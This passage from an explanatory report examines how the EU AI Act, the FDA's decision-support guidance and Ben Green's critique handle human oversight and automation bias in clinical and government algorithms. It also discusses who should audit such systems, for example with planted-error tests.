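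*Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, defined as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the output. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law treats this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

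*Article 15* requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, and providers must state in the instructions the accuracy and the metrics they used. Systems that continue to learn must have safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system according to its instructions, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

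None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14, 15 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as asylum and criminal proceedings | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

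Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A privately run hospital could therefore use an unchanged alert for years without it coming under these rules. The amendments do help with auditing for bias by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct it.

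The articles don't require anyone to measure how overseers perform. A provider must declare the system's accuracy, but not the accuracy of the staff who use it, and no article specifies how much time an overseer must have. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. In Feng and colleagues' surgery example, a control chart took about half a year to detect a shift. By then, a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period might have started deleting the records from before the shift.

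Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how Article 14 divides responsibility. The duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, but the bias arises at the deployer, which controls workload, training and working conditions. The provider could treat a warning in the manual as enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should instead require measures that make the bias less likely, and that technical standards should refer to current research.

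Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a single bad decision does not prove bias and often nobody knows what the right decision was. A planted-error test largely solves this problem, since the auditor knows the correct answers and can compare people with and without the advice. The test could also detect too much distrust of the advice, which worries Laux and Ruschemeier too. A provider that wants to show compliance might encourage staff to doubt every output, which would lead them to reject more of the correct ones.

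### What the FDA says about urgent decisions

American law addresses the same problem through its definition of a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Congress exempted some decision-support software from that definition in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026. A further correction followed later that month.

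The FDA guidance sets out four criteria, and software must meet all of them to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

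Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for that review. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke from patient information and raises an alert. For a tool that predicts cardiovascular events, the FDA intends to enforce device requirements if the tool predicts an event within 24 hours, but not if it uses the same data to predict future risk in general. Mammography software is a device because it analyses images, regardless of how much time the radiologist has.

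The 2022 guidance treated time-critical use as a failure of the third criterion. National Law Review notes that the 2026 revision removed most of that language and added the urgency of the decision and the level of automation to the discussion of the fourth criterion. This puts the emphasis in the right place, since the problem with an urgent alert is the lack of time to check it.

The guidance defines automation bias by the same commission and omission errors as the aviation research. It then says that the bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information, citing a 2004 paper by Cummings. This psychological claim is too confident, given the mixed results of the experiments with time limits, but the FDA's legal conclusion doesn't depend on it. Software fails the fourth criterion if a nurse cannot review the basis for its alert, whether she tends to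 accept alerts or ignore them.

For software that supports non-urgent decisions, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the inputs, the development data and the validation results, including groups in which performance is untested or varies. It says some developers may also need usability testing to find out whether professionals can review the software's recommendations. The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in another way.

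The FDA judges urgency by the software's intended use, which is the weak point because a vendor can describe a message as suitable for unhurried review even if staff spend only seconds on it. An auditor who finds this mismatch in the first step should treat the system as time-critical. Software that counts as a device falls under the FDA's oversight, but the guidance does not prescribe a planted-error test for devices either.

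### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 of them and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people cannot. The policies therefore give a false sense of security. A government can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can avoid responsibility by blaming that person.

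Green would instead make institutions responsible. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The hotline workers in Allegheny County and the clinicians using TREWS caught many errors, but they had their own information and some freedom to use it. These examples support oversight under those conditions, not in general, so they are limited grounds for calling Green's account of the evidence too pessimistic.

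Gaube and colleagues accept part of the criticism of human oversight. They warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and they cite Green's point that oversight may sometimes be impossible. They propose designing oversight better and spreading it over several layers. Laux and Ruschemeier also prefer to strengthen the legal duties, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

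Approval before adoption also cannot catch what changes afterwards. An agency's evidence may be sound when the public approves a system but out of date two years later, so Green's institutional review would still need people to watch individual outputs and experts to check a sample.

Green's criticism is still persuasive where oversight has not been tested. UnitedHealth and the Israeli army both defended their systems by pointing to the doctors or analysts involved. Both defences depend on what those people did with the time and authority they had, which a written policy cannot establish. The planted-error test provides the evidence Green wants from agencies. If staff fail it, the organisation should not count their presence as a safeguard, and should ask whether the system would be acceptable without them.

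### Who should carry out the audit

The vendor knows the model best but has the most to gain from a good result. Even an honest vendor can get a higher AUROC depending on how it defines a true case, as the sepsis audits showed, so someone else should choose the definition.

Only a hospital can easily carry out the later steps, because it has the patients, the logs and the overseers. But it also has conflicts of interest, since its managers may have chosen the system and spent money installing it. Article 26 may even discourage it from looking closely, because a deployer that finds a serious risk must suspend the system. The same article ties monitoring to the instructions for use, which the vendor writes.

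Outside researchers are freer to publish unfavorable results, but they depend on others for access. They can learn a good deal without the model's code. The Michigan researchers needed only stored scores and patient records to test version 1 of Epic's model, but they had to know its inputs to explain the label leakage. For a test with planted errors, the auditor needs a copy of the real interface with outputs the auditor can control, which vendors may be less willing to provide.

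Hospitals should negotiate audit access before they buy a system. The contract should let them keep every score with its time and software version, require notice of changes, provide a test copy of the interface and allow outside auditors to publish their findings. In the EU, the amended AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the provider or deployer. That provision doesn't cover university researchers, so they would still need access through the contract.

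No auditor is free of interests, so how the work is divided matters more than finding a neutral auditor. Clinicians and patients can decide how many false alerts are acceptable, and someone outside the vendor and the purchasing department can set the stopping rules. Physicians who review charts should not see the scores, and the auditor's fee should not depend on the verdict. The auditor should not share individual test results, because staff who fear discipline may accept every alert, and the audit would then measure their fear of blame instead of their judgement.
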